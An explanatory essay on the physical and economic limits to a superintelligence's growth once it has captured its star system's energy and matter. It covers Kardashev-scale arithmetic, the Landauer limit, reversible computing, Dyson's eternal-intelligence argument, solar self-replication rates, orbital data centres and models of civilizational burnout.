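# Whether intelligence that exhausts its local resources can expand any further

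## What it would mean for a mind to run out of resources

A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires it to be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It would need matter to build its computers and energy to run them. Its local resources are all the matter and energy it could get without travelling to another star. If it kept growing, it would eventually be using all of them. Writers on the far future disagree about whether its growth would stop there.

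The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler discussed this question in *The Physics of Immortality, Threats to Terran Society, & Self-Replicating Nanotechnology* (2006). Kurzweil expected intelligence to "saturate the matter and energy in our vicinity" and then expand from there. He thought it might fill the universe in a few centuries if technology could get around the speed of light, but would otherwise take billions of years. Tipler answered that the shortcuts Kurzweil had in mind, such as wormholes, contradict the laws of physics as physicists now understand them.

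In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that intelligence can grow "in", by computing with finer and finer grains of matter, or "out", by using more of the stuff in the universe. He thought inward growth would meet a barrier somewhere below the scale of atoms, that this would push growth outward, and that intelligence would fill the solar system sometime in the 22nd century.

So far, most growth has been inward. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1950. World energy demand grew only about six-fold over roughly the same period, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). A mind can therefore become much more capable without using much more power,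 at least for a while, so one that runs short of energy may still have room to improve.

### Stocks, flows and three meanings of "exhausted"

Some resources are stocks and some are flows. A stock is a fixed quantity, like the coal in a seam or the iron in an asteroid, so using it faster empties it sooner. A flow, like sunlight, arrives at its own rate, and nobody can use next year's share today. Human civilization gets most of its energy from stocks, with fossil fuels making up 86 percent of the world's supply in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. A mind that had outgrown its planet would more likely rely on a flow. It could gather its star's light with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light.

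Starlight ultimately comes from a stock, since a star shines by losing mass. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) call the total light available in a region the "luminosity limit" and set a much higher limit at the energy contained in the mass itself. The Sun, for example, turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over some 10 billion years as an ordinary star.

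With that in hand, the claim that a mind has exhausted its home system could mean any of three things:

- It has captured everything. Its collectors intercept all the Sun's light, and no unclaimed asteroid remains.
- It has committed everything. Every watt and every tonne already has a job.
- It has spent everything, irreversibly, as a fire spends wood. No usable energy remains.

A mind that has captured all its local resources and put them to use still has abundant energy and matter. Its star will deliver the same power next year, and the mind can use that power for something else. It can also reuse the atoms in a dismantled computer, although rearranging them takes energy. Sending something to another star would mean giving up some other use of these resources, but that could be very little by the mind's standards. One billionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 20,000 times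 the power human civilization uses today.

Only irreversible consumption takes away the means to leave, and for a mind living on sunlight that is billions of years off. A mind could run out sooner by mining its star for fuel, a possibility that Haqq-Misra and colleagues take seriously. If it used energy at a million times the Sun's present output and converted mass to energy perfectly, the Sun's mass would last about 15 million years. With fusion, which releases less than one percent of the fuel's mass as energy, it would last around 100,000 years. Even at that rate, the mind would have a very long warning. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would strand itself by using up its home needs the third meaning, and also has to explain why it would burn the last of its fuel without setting a little aside.

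The second meaning should be taken more seriously than this arithmetic suggests. "The mind can give next year's power a different job" assumes that someone can reassign that power. If the solar system held many competing minds, each using all its power just to keep up with its rivals, there might be none to spare even though the total was enormous. The minds would have a coordination problem, but energy would still be arriving.

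### The scales involved

Four sizes of territory come up repeatedly: a planet, a star and everything orbiting it, a galaxy, and the affectable universe, which is the region that something leaving here today at the speed of light could eventually reach. The affectable universe has an edge because the expansion of space carries distant enough galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them.

The usual yardstick for the first three is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. A Type I civilization uses the energy available to a planet, Type II that of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised it in 1964 while working out how much power an extraterrestrial civilization could put into a radio transmitter. His own Type I was simply humanity as he found it, at 4 × 10¹² watts, and the planetary reading came later. The modern version,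 which Gurses uses, turns the types into a continuous index:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, Type II to 10²⁶ and Type III to 10³⁶, so each whole step multiplies power by ten billion.

Humanity is well short of the first step. Gurses takes the world's total energy supply in 2025 as 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), which averages out to 1.9 × 10¹³ watts and gives K = 0.73. Agencies count energy differently, and Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency total of 655 exajoules for the same year. Both totals average out to about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that, and human energy use is about one part in 9,000 of what Earth intercepts. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts human use at about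 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's total output.

These ratios look less hopeless when counted in doublings, as in the table. The count starts from the 2025 figure and uses Kardashev's round number of 100 billion Suns for the galaxy. The table applies two growth rates: the 2 percent a year that *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives as the industrial-era average, and the 1.3 percent that the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports for 2025.

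| Energy source | Power (watts) | Doublings from today | Years at 2% | Years at 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 460 | 710 |
| Whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 1,550 | 2,370 |
| Whole output of the galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 81 | 2,830 | 4,340 |

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) extends the historical trend in the same way and puts the three marks at about the years 2600, 4100 and 5600. The galactic date cannot be right at any growth rate, because the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across and nobody can cross it in a few thousand years. The other dates assume a constant growth rate, but the actual rate changes over time, so they should not be treated as forecasts. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7 percent a year, in line with the data of his day, and at that rate the Sun's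 full output would be only about 450 years away.

Kurzweil's 22nd-century date requires even faster growth. To use the Sun's entire output by 2200, civilization would have to double its energy use about every four years, while a doubling at current rates takes 40 to 55 years. His forecast extrapolates from computing, which he saw multiplying a thousandfold every decade, and it assumes that collectors and power plants could eventually multiply about as fast as chips. Machines that build machines might achieve this, but energy use so far shows no sign of such growth.

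The Kardashev scale also makes it easy to confuse using more energy with occupying more space. Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that these are separate assumptions, and they compare the scale with ten scenarios for Earth's technology a thousand years from now. In one, civilization extends from Venus to Neptune on about a third more energy than it uses today. Only one of the ten passes the Type I mark. All ten keep biological humans and a living Earth, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do, but they show that a civilization can spread out without first running short of resources at home.

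### Steady growth, runaway growth and the intelligence explosion

The table assumes exponential growth, in which a quantity p grows in proportion to its size: dp/dt = rp. The growth rate r is constant, so the doubling time is too, and p stays finite at every date, however large it becomes.

Some processes grow faster than exponentially because their growth rate rises as the quantity grows. The simplest case is dp/dt = ap², whose solution is p = 1/(a(t_c − t)). As t approaches the critical date t_c, the denominator approaches zero and p goes to infinity. *Financial bubbles* (2014) works through an example with a population that starts at 2 percent growth a year and doubles its growth rate each time it doubles in size. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years.

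A finite-time singularity is a point at which a growth equation gives an infinite value after a finite time, so the equation must fail before then. Human population is the standard example. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of known history, on curves that reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted that date as a change of regime, which had already begun when population growth peaked around 1970. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) suggests why the old trend had to end. Its characteristic time for growth was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago, and it could not keep shrinking once it reached about one human lifetime.

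The logistic equation adds a carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support, and growth levels off as the population nears it. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* lets the carrying capacity grow too, and if the capacity grows faster than the population, the population again grows toward infinity. A mind that has used up its local resources has reached its carrying capacity. Whether its growth levels off depends on whether it can raise that capacity, and how quickly.

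People often use "singularity" in another sense, to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI progresses very rapidly because AI systems build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than humans can, and that machine could design a better one again. Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time it takes to design their successors. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, as in the population example. Either explosion could happen without the other. Chalmers adds that physics rules out the infinite version of both but leaves plenty of room above the human level.

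An intelligence explosion can therefore be real, very fast and finite. If the resulting minds were good at building power plants as well as designing software, they would reach the limits of their local resources sooner, perhaps much sooner. The explosion would not determine what happens after that.

### Where the answers divide

There are three main answers. The first is that growth ends at home, because the civilization collapses or chooses to stop. The second is that growth turns inward. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis, for example, advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser forms of computing instead of spreading through space. The third is that growth continues outward, probably through self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves and other machinery from material they find on arrival.

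Much of the disagreement comes from treating "can it expand any further?" as one question when it contains at least four. First, does such a mind have enough resources left to make the trip? Second, can it keep growing at the same rate once it has left? An expanding civilization might acquire stars forever and still never again double as fast as it did at home. Third, would it gain anything by leaving if it wants to think faster and even the fastest possible message takes years to reach the new territory? Fourth, would anyone stop it, whether a rival at home, a neighbour who had already claimed the next star, or its own makers? Kurzweil answers yes to the first and third questions and hardly addresses the fourth. On the second, he relies on a way around the speed of light that he himself called a conjecture.

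## How much intelligence one star system could support

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much AI could improve before reaching physical limits. It measures this improvement in effective compute, the amount of computing that today's methods would need to get the same result. If new software lets one computer do what used to take ten, effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude without any new hardware.

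| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Needs more energy? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | No |
| More efficient chips | 6 | No |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | Yes |
| More chips, using all the Sun's light | 9 more | Yes |

The total is 32. Forethought, a research institute, called this a rough note and excluded regulation, diminishing returns and anything else that might stop progress earlier. The four rows also vary widely in reliability.

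### Where the numbers come from

The software figure starts with the human brain. A person learns for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, on a brain that may do the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. That makes 10²⁴ operations in total. Forethought assumed that training a future model, which it called GPT-6, would take 10²⁹ operations, each about as useful as one of the brain's. On those assumptions, AI training could become five orders of magnitude more efficient just by matching the brain.

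The brain is not the best possible learner either, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for that. Going by the ratio of data to size that works best for language models, humans see far too little data for the number of connections in their brains, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. They also spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to their work (a factor of 3 to 10) and learn from mediocre material (3 to 300). Biology restricts how a brain can be wired (3 to 100). The paper also includes smaller factors for the variation between people, better learning algorithms, and the slowness of coordinating through language.

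Multiplying all the low guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives fourteen. Davidson and Houlden thought fourteen was "extremely high", suspected some double counting, and cut it to ten. Adding the five orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This is easily the weakest of the four figures. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author said the estimates came from interviewing people about how learning might improve beyond the brain and how big they guessed the gains would be, and called the results "especially speculative". Twelve orders of magnitude means that a fixed set of computers could eventually produce an AI as capable as today's methods would produce with a trillion times the hardware. It does not mean that a trillionth of the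 hardware could run today's AI, since that requires some minimum amount of computing however clever the software is.

The chip-production rows are better supported, but parts of them need correcting. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share might rise a hundredfold. The share has risen since. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and 485 in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The IEA puts the 2025 figure at 1.5 percent of world demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50 percent during 2025. If those sites accounted for 10 to 20 percent of data-centre demand in 2024, as Forethought assumed, they used roughly 60 to 125 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's electricity. The true figure is unlikely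 to be above 0.65 percent, because even if AI-focused sites caused the whole 70 terawatt-hour increase, growth of 50 percent would bring them to only 210 terawatt-hours. These corrections reduce the remaining room for growth by a fraction of one order of magnitude.

The next step is a bigger problem because it has solar power on Earth multiplying civilization's energy supply by 3,000. That would be nearly 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Clouds, the atmosphere and the angle of the ground cut the usable amount to about a quarter, before any losses in the panels, according to the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020). In Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* (2026), a solar fleet covering all the world's land delivers only 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Four orders of magnitude looks safer than five for an AI confined to Earth.

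For the whole Sun, however, Forethought's total is too low. AI-focused data centres now draw something like 10¹⁰ watts on average and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶, which leaves room for growth of between 16 and 17 orders of magnitude, where Forethought has 14. Most of the difference arises because Forethought caps AI at 30 percent of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Those limits would not apply to a mind that used a star's whole output for thinking.

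### The Landauer limit

The efficiency of chips has a ceiling that follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it forces it into one particular state whatever it held before, so the memory becomes more orderly. The second law forbids total disorder (entropy) from falling, so the surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly, which in practice means that they absorb heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount in 1961:

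E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is called the Landauer limit. At room temperature, about 300 K, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought converts erasures into operations by considering a chip that works with 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two such numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. Allowing a little extra for intermediate steps makes ten erasures per operation, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Good chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³. The difference is 6.5 orders of magnitude, and Forethought expects the current way of making chips to deliver about two of them.

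Multiplying this ceiling by the Sun's output gives the most that a mind could do with ordinary computing at room temperature:

3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule × 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second ≈ 10⁴⁶ operations per second

At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain, that equals 10³¹ brains, or more than 10²¹ for every person now alive.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic, though. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, nearly all of which discard information. Getting down to ten would require a circuit that discards almost no information internally. Without one, the ceiling would be perhaps thirty times lower. Reaching the Landauer limit also requires working slowly, and a real machine would use extra energy to be fast and reliable. These corrections matter little for a number as large as 10⁴⁶, but they make it an upper limit rather than a description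 of a practical machine.

### Heat, cold and reversible computing

In Landauer's formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits with each joule. At 30 K, the same sunlight can power ten times as many erasures as at 300 K.

The difficulty is getting rid of heat. All the energy a mind uses eventually turns into heat, and in space the only practical way to lose it is to radiate it. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a surface ten times colder needs 10,000 times the area to shed the same heat. The table applies this to a swarm that uses the Sun's full output and radiates outward from a sphere. An AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun. In the last column, the mass of all the planets is spread evenly over the sphere.

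| Temperature | Operations per second | Radius of the sphere | Planetary mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 10⁴⁶ | 1.7 AU (just beyond Mars) | 3,200 kg |
| 30 K | 10⁴⁷ | 170 AU (nearly six times as far as Neptune) | 0.3 kg |
| 3 K | 10⁴⁸ | 17,000 AU (a quarter of a light-year) | 0.03 g |

The design in the coldest row is close to the limit on cooling, because the faint radiation left over from the early universe keeps everything exposed to it at 2.7 K or more. It would also barely work as a computer, since most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, each square metre would contain less material than a soap film of the same area, and a signal would take half a year to cross it. Cooling might realistically gain one order of magnitude.

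A mind with plenty of energy but too little material would run its computers hot. Doubling the temperature would let each square metre of surface shed sixteen times as much heat, while each erasure would require twice as much energy, so the same surface could support eight times as many erasures. The best temperature therefore depends on which resource runs out first.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a machine can do any computation reversibly if it uses extra time and memory to record every step, copy out the answer, and then run in reverse until the record is blank again.

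Forethought says only that reversible computing "could conceivably go further still", but a simple model gives a sense of how much further. In many reversible designs, the energy an operation wastes is proportional to how fast it runs. Suppose N devices each do f operations a second and waste cf joules on each one, where c is a constant. The total power is then P = cNf², and the total rate of work is

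R = Nf = √(NP/c)

If P stays fixed at the output of one star, the mind can still speed up by adding devices and running each of them more slowly. But the work done grows only as the square root of the hardware, so a thousand times the work takes a million times the hardware. Devices also make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the faulty bit, so the Landauer limit still applies to error correction. Reversible computing would mostly replace a shortage of energy with a shortage of matter, so a mind that had mastered it might want planets more than stars.

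### Running out of resources and running out of improvement

Improving software takes no new matter or energy, so a mind could keep improving after it had captured all the Sun's light. It could also perfect its software while most of the solar system was still unused.

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper in which the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in roughly a century, exponentially growing computing would need all the sunlight reaching Earth, even if hardware became more than 10⁷ times as efficient. They concluded that a superhuman AI would have to arrive and transform civilization before then, or the energy shortage would prevent it. That conclusion follows only if a cleverer AI needs proportionately more computing. The IEA finds that improvements in hardware and software have together been cutting the energy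 used per AI task by at least a factor of ten a year.

Total energy consumption has still risen, because people took on more demanding tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. Better software has so far made energy more valuable, and the same might be true for a superintelligence.

An intelligence growing within one star system would probably use up its software gains before its energy supply. A software gain of twelve orders of magnitude is 40 doublings, and going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes 44, but the software doublings could come much faster. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, counting hardware and software together, and at that pace twelve orders would take twelve years. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives even odds that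 AI improving its own software would make progress accelerate, even without better or more chips. It suggests that effective compute might conceivably double every day at the theoretical extreme, which would exhaust the twelve orders in 40 days. Hardware and energy use would grow more slowly, because chip factories take years to build and power stations and spacecraft are slow to build too. Unless the limits on software are much further away than Forethought estimates, an intelligence that had filled its star system would have little left to gain from better programs, and would need better physics or more resources to do more per second.

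### Whether a fixed stock could last for ever

A patient intelligence might not care how fast it thinks. If it could make a finite store of energy last forever, it would never need to leave its star system.

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that this is possible. He assumed that a mind's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, and so is the energy each thought costs. The power it needs is then proportional to temperature squared. As the universe expands and cools, the mind can cool as well, thinking ever more slowly and cheaply. Suppose its temperature falls as t^(−3/4), where t is time. Then

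total thoughts ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt = 4t^(1/4), which grows without limit,

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3/2) dt, which converges to a finite amount.

This simple version fails because of waste heat. In Dyson's model, the maximum heat a mind can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, faster than its power needs fall, so below a certain temperature it would overheat if it thought continuously. Dyson proposed that the mind think in bursts and hibernate for longer and longer periods between them, radiating heat all the time. He calculated that a finite amount of energy would still support an infinite amount of thought. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, he estimated that the energy needed to keep going forever would equal a few hours of the Sun's output.

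Nineteen years later, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied to Dyson in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). In a universe that accelerates for ever, empty space has a minimum temperature of around 10⁻³⁰ K. Once a mind has cooled to that temperature, each erasure uses at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store allows only a finite number of erasures. Krauss and Starkman also argued that, even without acceleration, hibernation needs an alarm clock, and a clock that works reliably for ever uses energy too. Dyson responded that a mind working with continuous quantities instead of bits might still survive for ever in a universe that did not accelerate. The universe does appear to be accelerating, though, so present evidence favours Krauss and Starkman.

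The amount of computation could be finite and still very large, because erasing a bit at 10⁻³⁰ K would take about 10³⁰ times less energy than erasing it at the temperature of space today. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković based their 2017 aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, on this ratio. They proposed that an advanced civilization might gather its resources early, go dormant, and do nearly all its computing trillions of years from now, when the colder universe would let it do about 10³⁰ times as much.

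Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, answered them in 2019 with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They pointed out that erasing a bit requires somewhere to put the disorder, but not necessarily energy. A computer can release the disorder as heat into the cosmic background, and the energy this takes depends on how cold the background is. But the universe today is full of things that are not yet as disordered as they could be, and a computer can move its disorder into those instead. Erasing one bit this way uses up one bit of order, whether it is done today or in a trillion years, so waiting gains nothing.

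The objection looks right, and it means a mind should measure its resources by the order in the matter and energy it controls. That supply is finite, and no schedule for using it can increase it. A star left shining while its owner sleeps also wastes that order, so a civilization that intended to wait would at least have to put out its stars first. To do more computation over its whole lifetime, even a patient mind would have to acquire more matter.

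### How fast a mind might fill the solar system

These limits matter in practice because several estimates suggest that filling a star system could take a few decades. The argument is that once robots can do every physical job, including making robots, industry can grow as fast as it can copy itself. Some writers call this an industrial explosion. American factories contain roughly twice as much capital, by value, as they produce in a year, which suggests a copying time of about two years with present technology, and perhaps one year under very good management. Much faster copying is possible, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

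Binder found that energy is the tightest constraint in an economy that runs on solar power. He used the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Nothing that relies on the system can keep doubling much faster than that. In an all-electric version of today's economy, the solar power sector would need about 1.6 years to replace itself. But most of a modern panel's bulk helps it survive decades of weather, and an economy that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last 25 years. So Binder designed a flimsy panel that lasts one year, with thin-film absorbers, cheap storage and as little metal as possible. With storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it produces the energy used to build it in about ten days. After he adds the factories, construction delays and transport of materials, the system could double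 every ten days to a month.

Going from today's 18 terawatts to Binder's 6,000 takes a little over eight doublings, or less than a year at his pace. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts and tin near 1,000, while copper would last until panels cover most of the land. Binder thinks seawater could supply the iodine and other designs could avoid the caesium.

The remaining 36 doublings would have to happen in space, which Binder's model does not cover, and the material would probably come from taking apart a planet such as Mercury. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output would take 440 years if each doubling took ten years, and 44 years if each took one. Kurzweil's 22nd-century date looked implausible against historical growth rates, but it would not be surprising if machines can copy themselves that quickly.

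Whether they can is much less certain than the arithmetic. Binder himself says that robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might be tighter constraints than energy and are harder to analyse from first principles. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the more basic assumption that a lack of sufficiently skilled workers is the main thing holding back physical technology. If experiments, permits or construction time matter more, many artificial experts would speed things up by less than these models suggest. Still, the conclusion is hard to overturn completely, because each doubling would have to take more than 20 million years for the job to outlast the billion years in which the Sun stays roughly as it is now.

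### What has reached orbit so far

Companies have begun trying to put AI data centres in space, where sunlight can be almost continuous. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a test satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). It will run experiments on the satellite for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). In earlier proton-beam tests, Google's chips kept working after nearly three times the radiation dose expected over a five-year mission. TechRepublic's *Google Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space* reports that the business case depends on launch prices falling below $200 a kilogram, which Google thinks could happen by the mid-2030s.

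Google's early research found that fundamental physics does not rule out computing in space, but Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With 'Project Suncatcher' Moonshot* (2025) lists heat, fast links to the ground and reliability as unsolved engineering problems. Satellites, like a Dyson swarm, can lose heat only by radiating it.

According to *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»* (Vasin, 2026), Elon Musk has promised that SpaceX will have 10 gigawatts of its Starmind computing satellites in orbit by the end of 2027, with launches starting early that year. That would roughly equal the average power of all the AI-focused data centres on Earth in 2025. Radiating that much heat at room temperature would require about 22 square kilometres of surface.

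On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for one million of these satellites. Under the licence, SpaceX must have half of them in orbit by November 2038 and the rest by 2040, but its first deadline, in November 2033, is for a single satellite. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, counts nine companies with such plans, five of them American, and says only SpaceX has won approval so far. Even if each of the million satellites used a full megawatt, together they would use about three parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

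## The view that growth ends at home, by collapse or by choice

If machines can copy themselves quickly, a superintelligence might fill the solar system within decades. But the civilization that built it could break down first, or the superintelligence could outgrow its supplies and collapse, or it could decide that it had enough. Astrobiologists have studied all these possibilities, mostly to explain why nobody has detected an alien civilization. Their most detailed argument for collapse starts from data about cities.

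### A growth equation for cities

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes within the same country. They found that many quantities follow a simple rule:

Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is the city's population, Y is the quantity of interest and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β describes how Y changes with population. If β is 1, a city with twice the people has twice as much Y. The table gives some of their exponents.

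| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | × 2.41 |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | × 2.23 |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | × 2.17 |
| Total electricity use (Germany) | 1.07 | × 2.10 |
| Household electricity use (Germany) | 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| Length of electrical cables (Germany) | 0.87 | × 1.83 |
| Petrol stations (US) | 0.77 | × 1.71 |

People in a big city share its cables and petrol stations, so the city needs fewer of them per person. Patents, wages and crimes come from people dealing with one another, and a bigger city offers more chances to do that. People also walk faster in larger cities.

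To turn this snapshot into a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city spends its resources on two things. It maintains the people it has, at a cost of R each per unit of time, and it adds new ones, at a cost of E each. So Y = RN + E(dN/dt), and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

When β is below 1, maintenance needs grow to match the resources coming in and the population levels off, much as an animal stops growing. When β equals 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, a city large enough to meet its maintenance needs grows faster than exponentially and approaches a finite-time singularity.

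Resources would run out before then, so growth has to stop or the equation has to change. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that a major innovation can change it, putting the city on a new curve with a later singularity. But the time to the next singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population when the new curve starts. This time shrinks as the city grows, so innovations have to come faster and faster to avoid stagnation or collapse.

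### Burnout and awakening

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) extended this argument to whole civilizations. On this theory, cities grow as they do because they bring people into contact. The internet also connects people who never meet, so a connected planet might behave like one enormous city with β above 1. Wong and Bartlett thought AI systems interacting with each other might push β higher still. They also expected the same pattern on other planets, since it depends on agents exchanging information, whatever they are made of.

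A civilization like this has to keep changing how it grows, even if it finds new sources of energy, because no finite supply can satisfy a demand that is heading for infinity. Each change has a deadline, and the time between deadlines keeps shrinking. The civilization's growing power also makes its accidents worse, as with climate change and nuclear weapons, and an accident can delay an urgent innovation. Eventually the civilization misses a deadline and collapses, or at least falls back to a weaker state. Wong and Bartlett called this "asymptotic burnout".

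The alternative is "homeostatic awakening". Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. An awakened civilization would understand where its growth was leading and reorganize itself around stability and well-being. It would have to work out how to change course before burnout, and some civilizations might see the danger but run out of time.

Wong and Bartlett suggested that few or no civilizations ever use the energy of a galaxy, because growth ends first, by collapse or by choice. They left open the possibility of a narrow route to that scale. They presented the whole account as a hypothesis with no direct evidence so far.

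Wong and Bartlett's examples of humanity changing course are encouraging but limited. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, cut the world's nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. In each case people recognized a particular danger and dealt with it while the world economy kept growing. Bhutan comes closer to what they had in mind, because its government aims to maximize "gross national happiness" instead of economic output, but they admitted that Bhutan was never near a burnout.

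### Whether a civilization could keep meeting the deadlines

Wong and Bartlett wrote that when β is between 1 and 2, the intervals between innovations add up to infinity, so a civilization could in theory survive forever by making each innovation on time. When β is above 2, they wrote, the intervals have a finite sum, so the civilization has a fixed maximum lifetime.

This is correct if the population rises by the same amount in each cycle. If N goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the intervals are proportional to 1, 1/2^(β−1), 1/3^(β−1) and so on, and their sum is finite only when β − 1 is greater than 1.

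The result changes if the population doubles in each cycle. Every interval is then the previous one multiplied by 2^(−(β−1)), which makes the total

first interval × 1 / (1 − 2^(−(β−1)))

With β = 1.2, the typical value for cities, each interval is 87 percent as long as the one before, and the total is about 7.7 times the first interval. With β = 1.07, the exponent for electricity use, the total is about 21 times the first interval. The total is finite for every β above 1.

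Doubling also fits the growth equation better. With β = 1.2 and maintenance left out, the population doubles in the first 13 percent of the time to the singularity and reaches 32 times its starting size by the halfway point. A civilization that always innovates at the same point in the cycle therefore multiplies its population by the same factor each time. To grow by fixed amounts, it would have to innovate after smaller and smaller percentage increases. Wong and Bartlett's model is therefore bleaker than they realized, because the fixed maximum lifetime they reserved for β above 2 should apply to any β above 1.

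Innovations could keep the intervals from shrinking by changing the other terms in the equation, since the interval depends on Y₀/E as well as on N. If E, the resources needed to add a person, rose by 15 percent every time the population doubled, the intervals would stop shrinking. Something like this may already be happening, since raising and educating a child takes far more resources in a rich society than in a poor one.

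For a superintelligence, the speed of innovation matters more than the number of deadlines. Suppose, for illustration, that N measures a civilization's energy use, which starts out growing at 1.3 percent a year, as it did in 2025, and that β is 1.2. The first doubling takes 50 years, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 385 years. If each innovation took 20 years, the civilization would fall behind after seven doublings, while still using less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. If each took six weeks, it would keep up through all 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's full output. Wong and Bartlett had human learning in mind, which takes a good part of a lifetime, but a machine might learn much faster.

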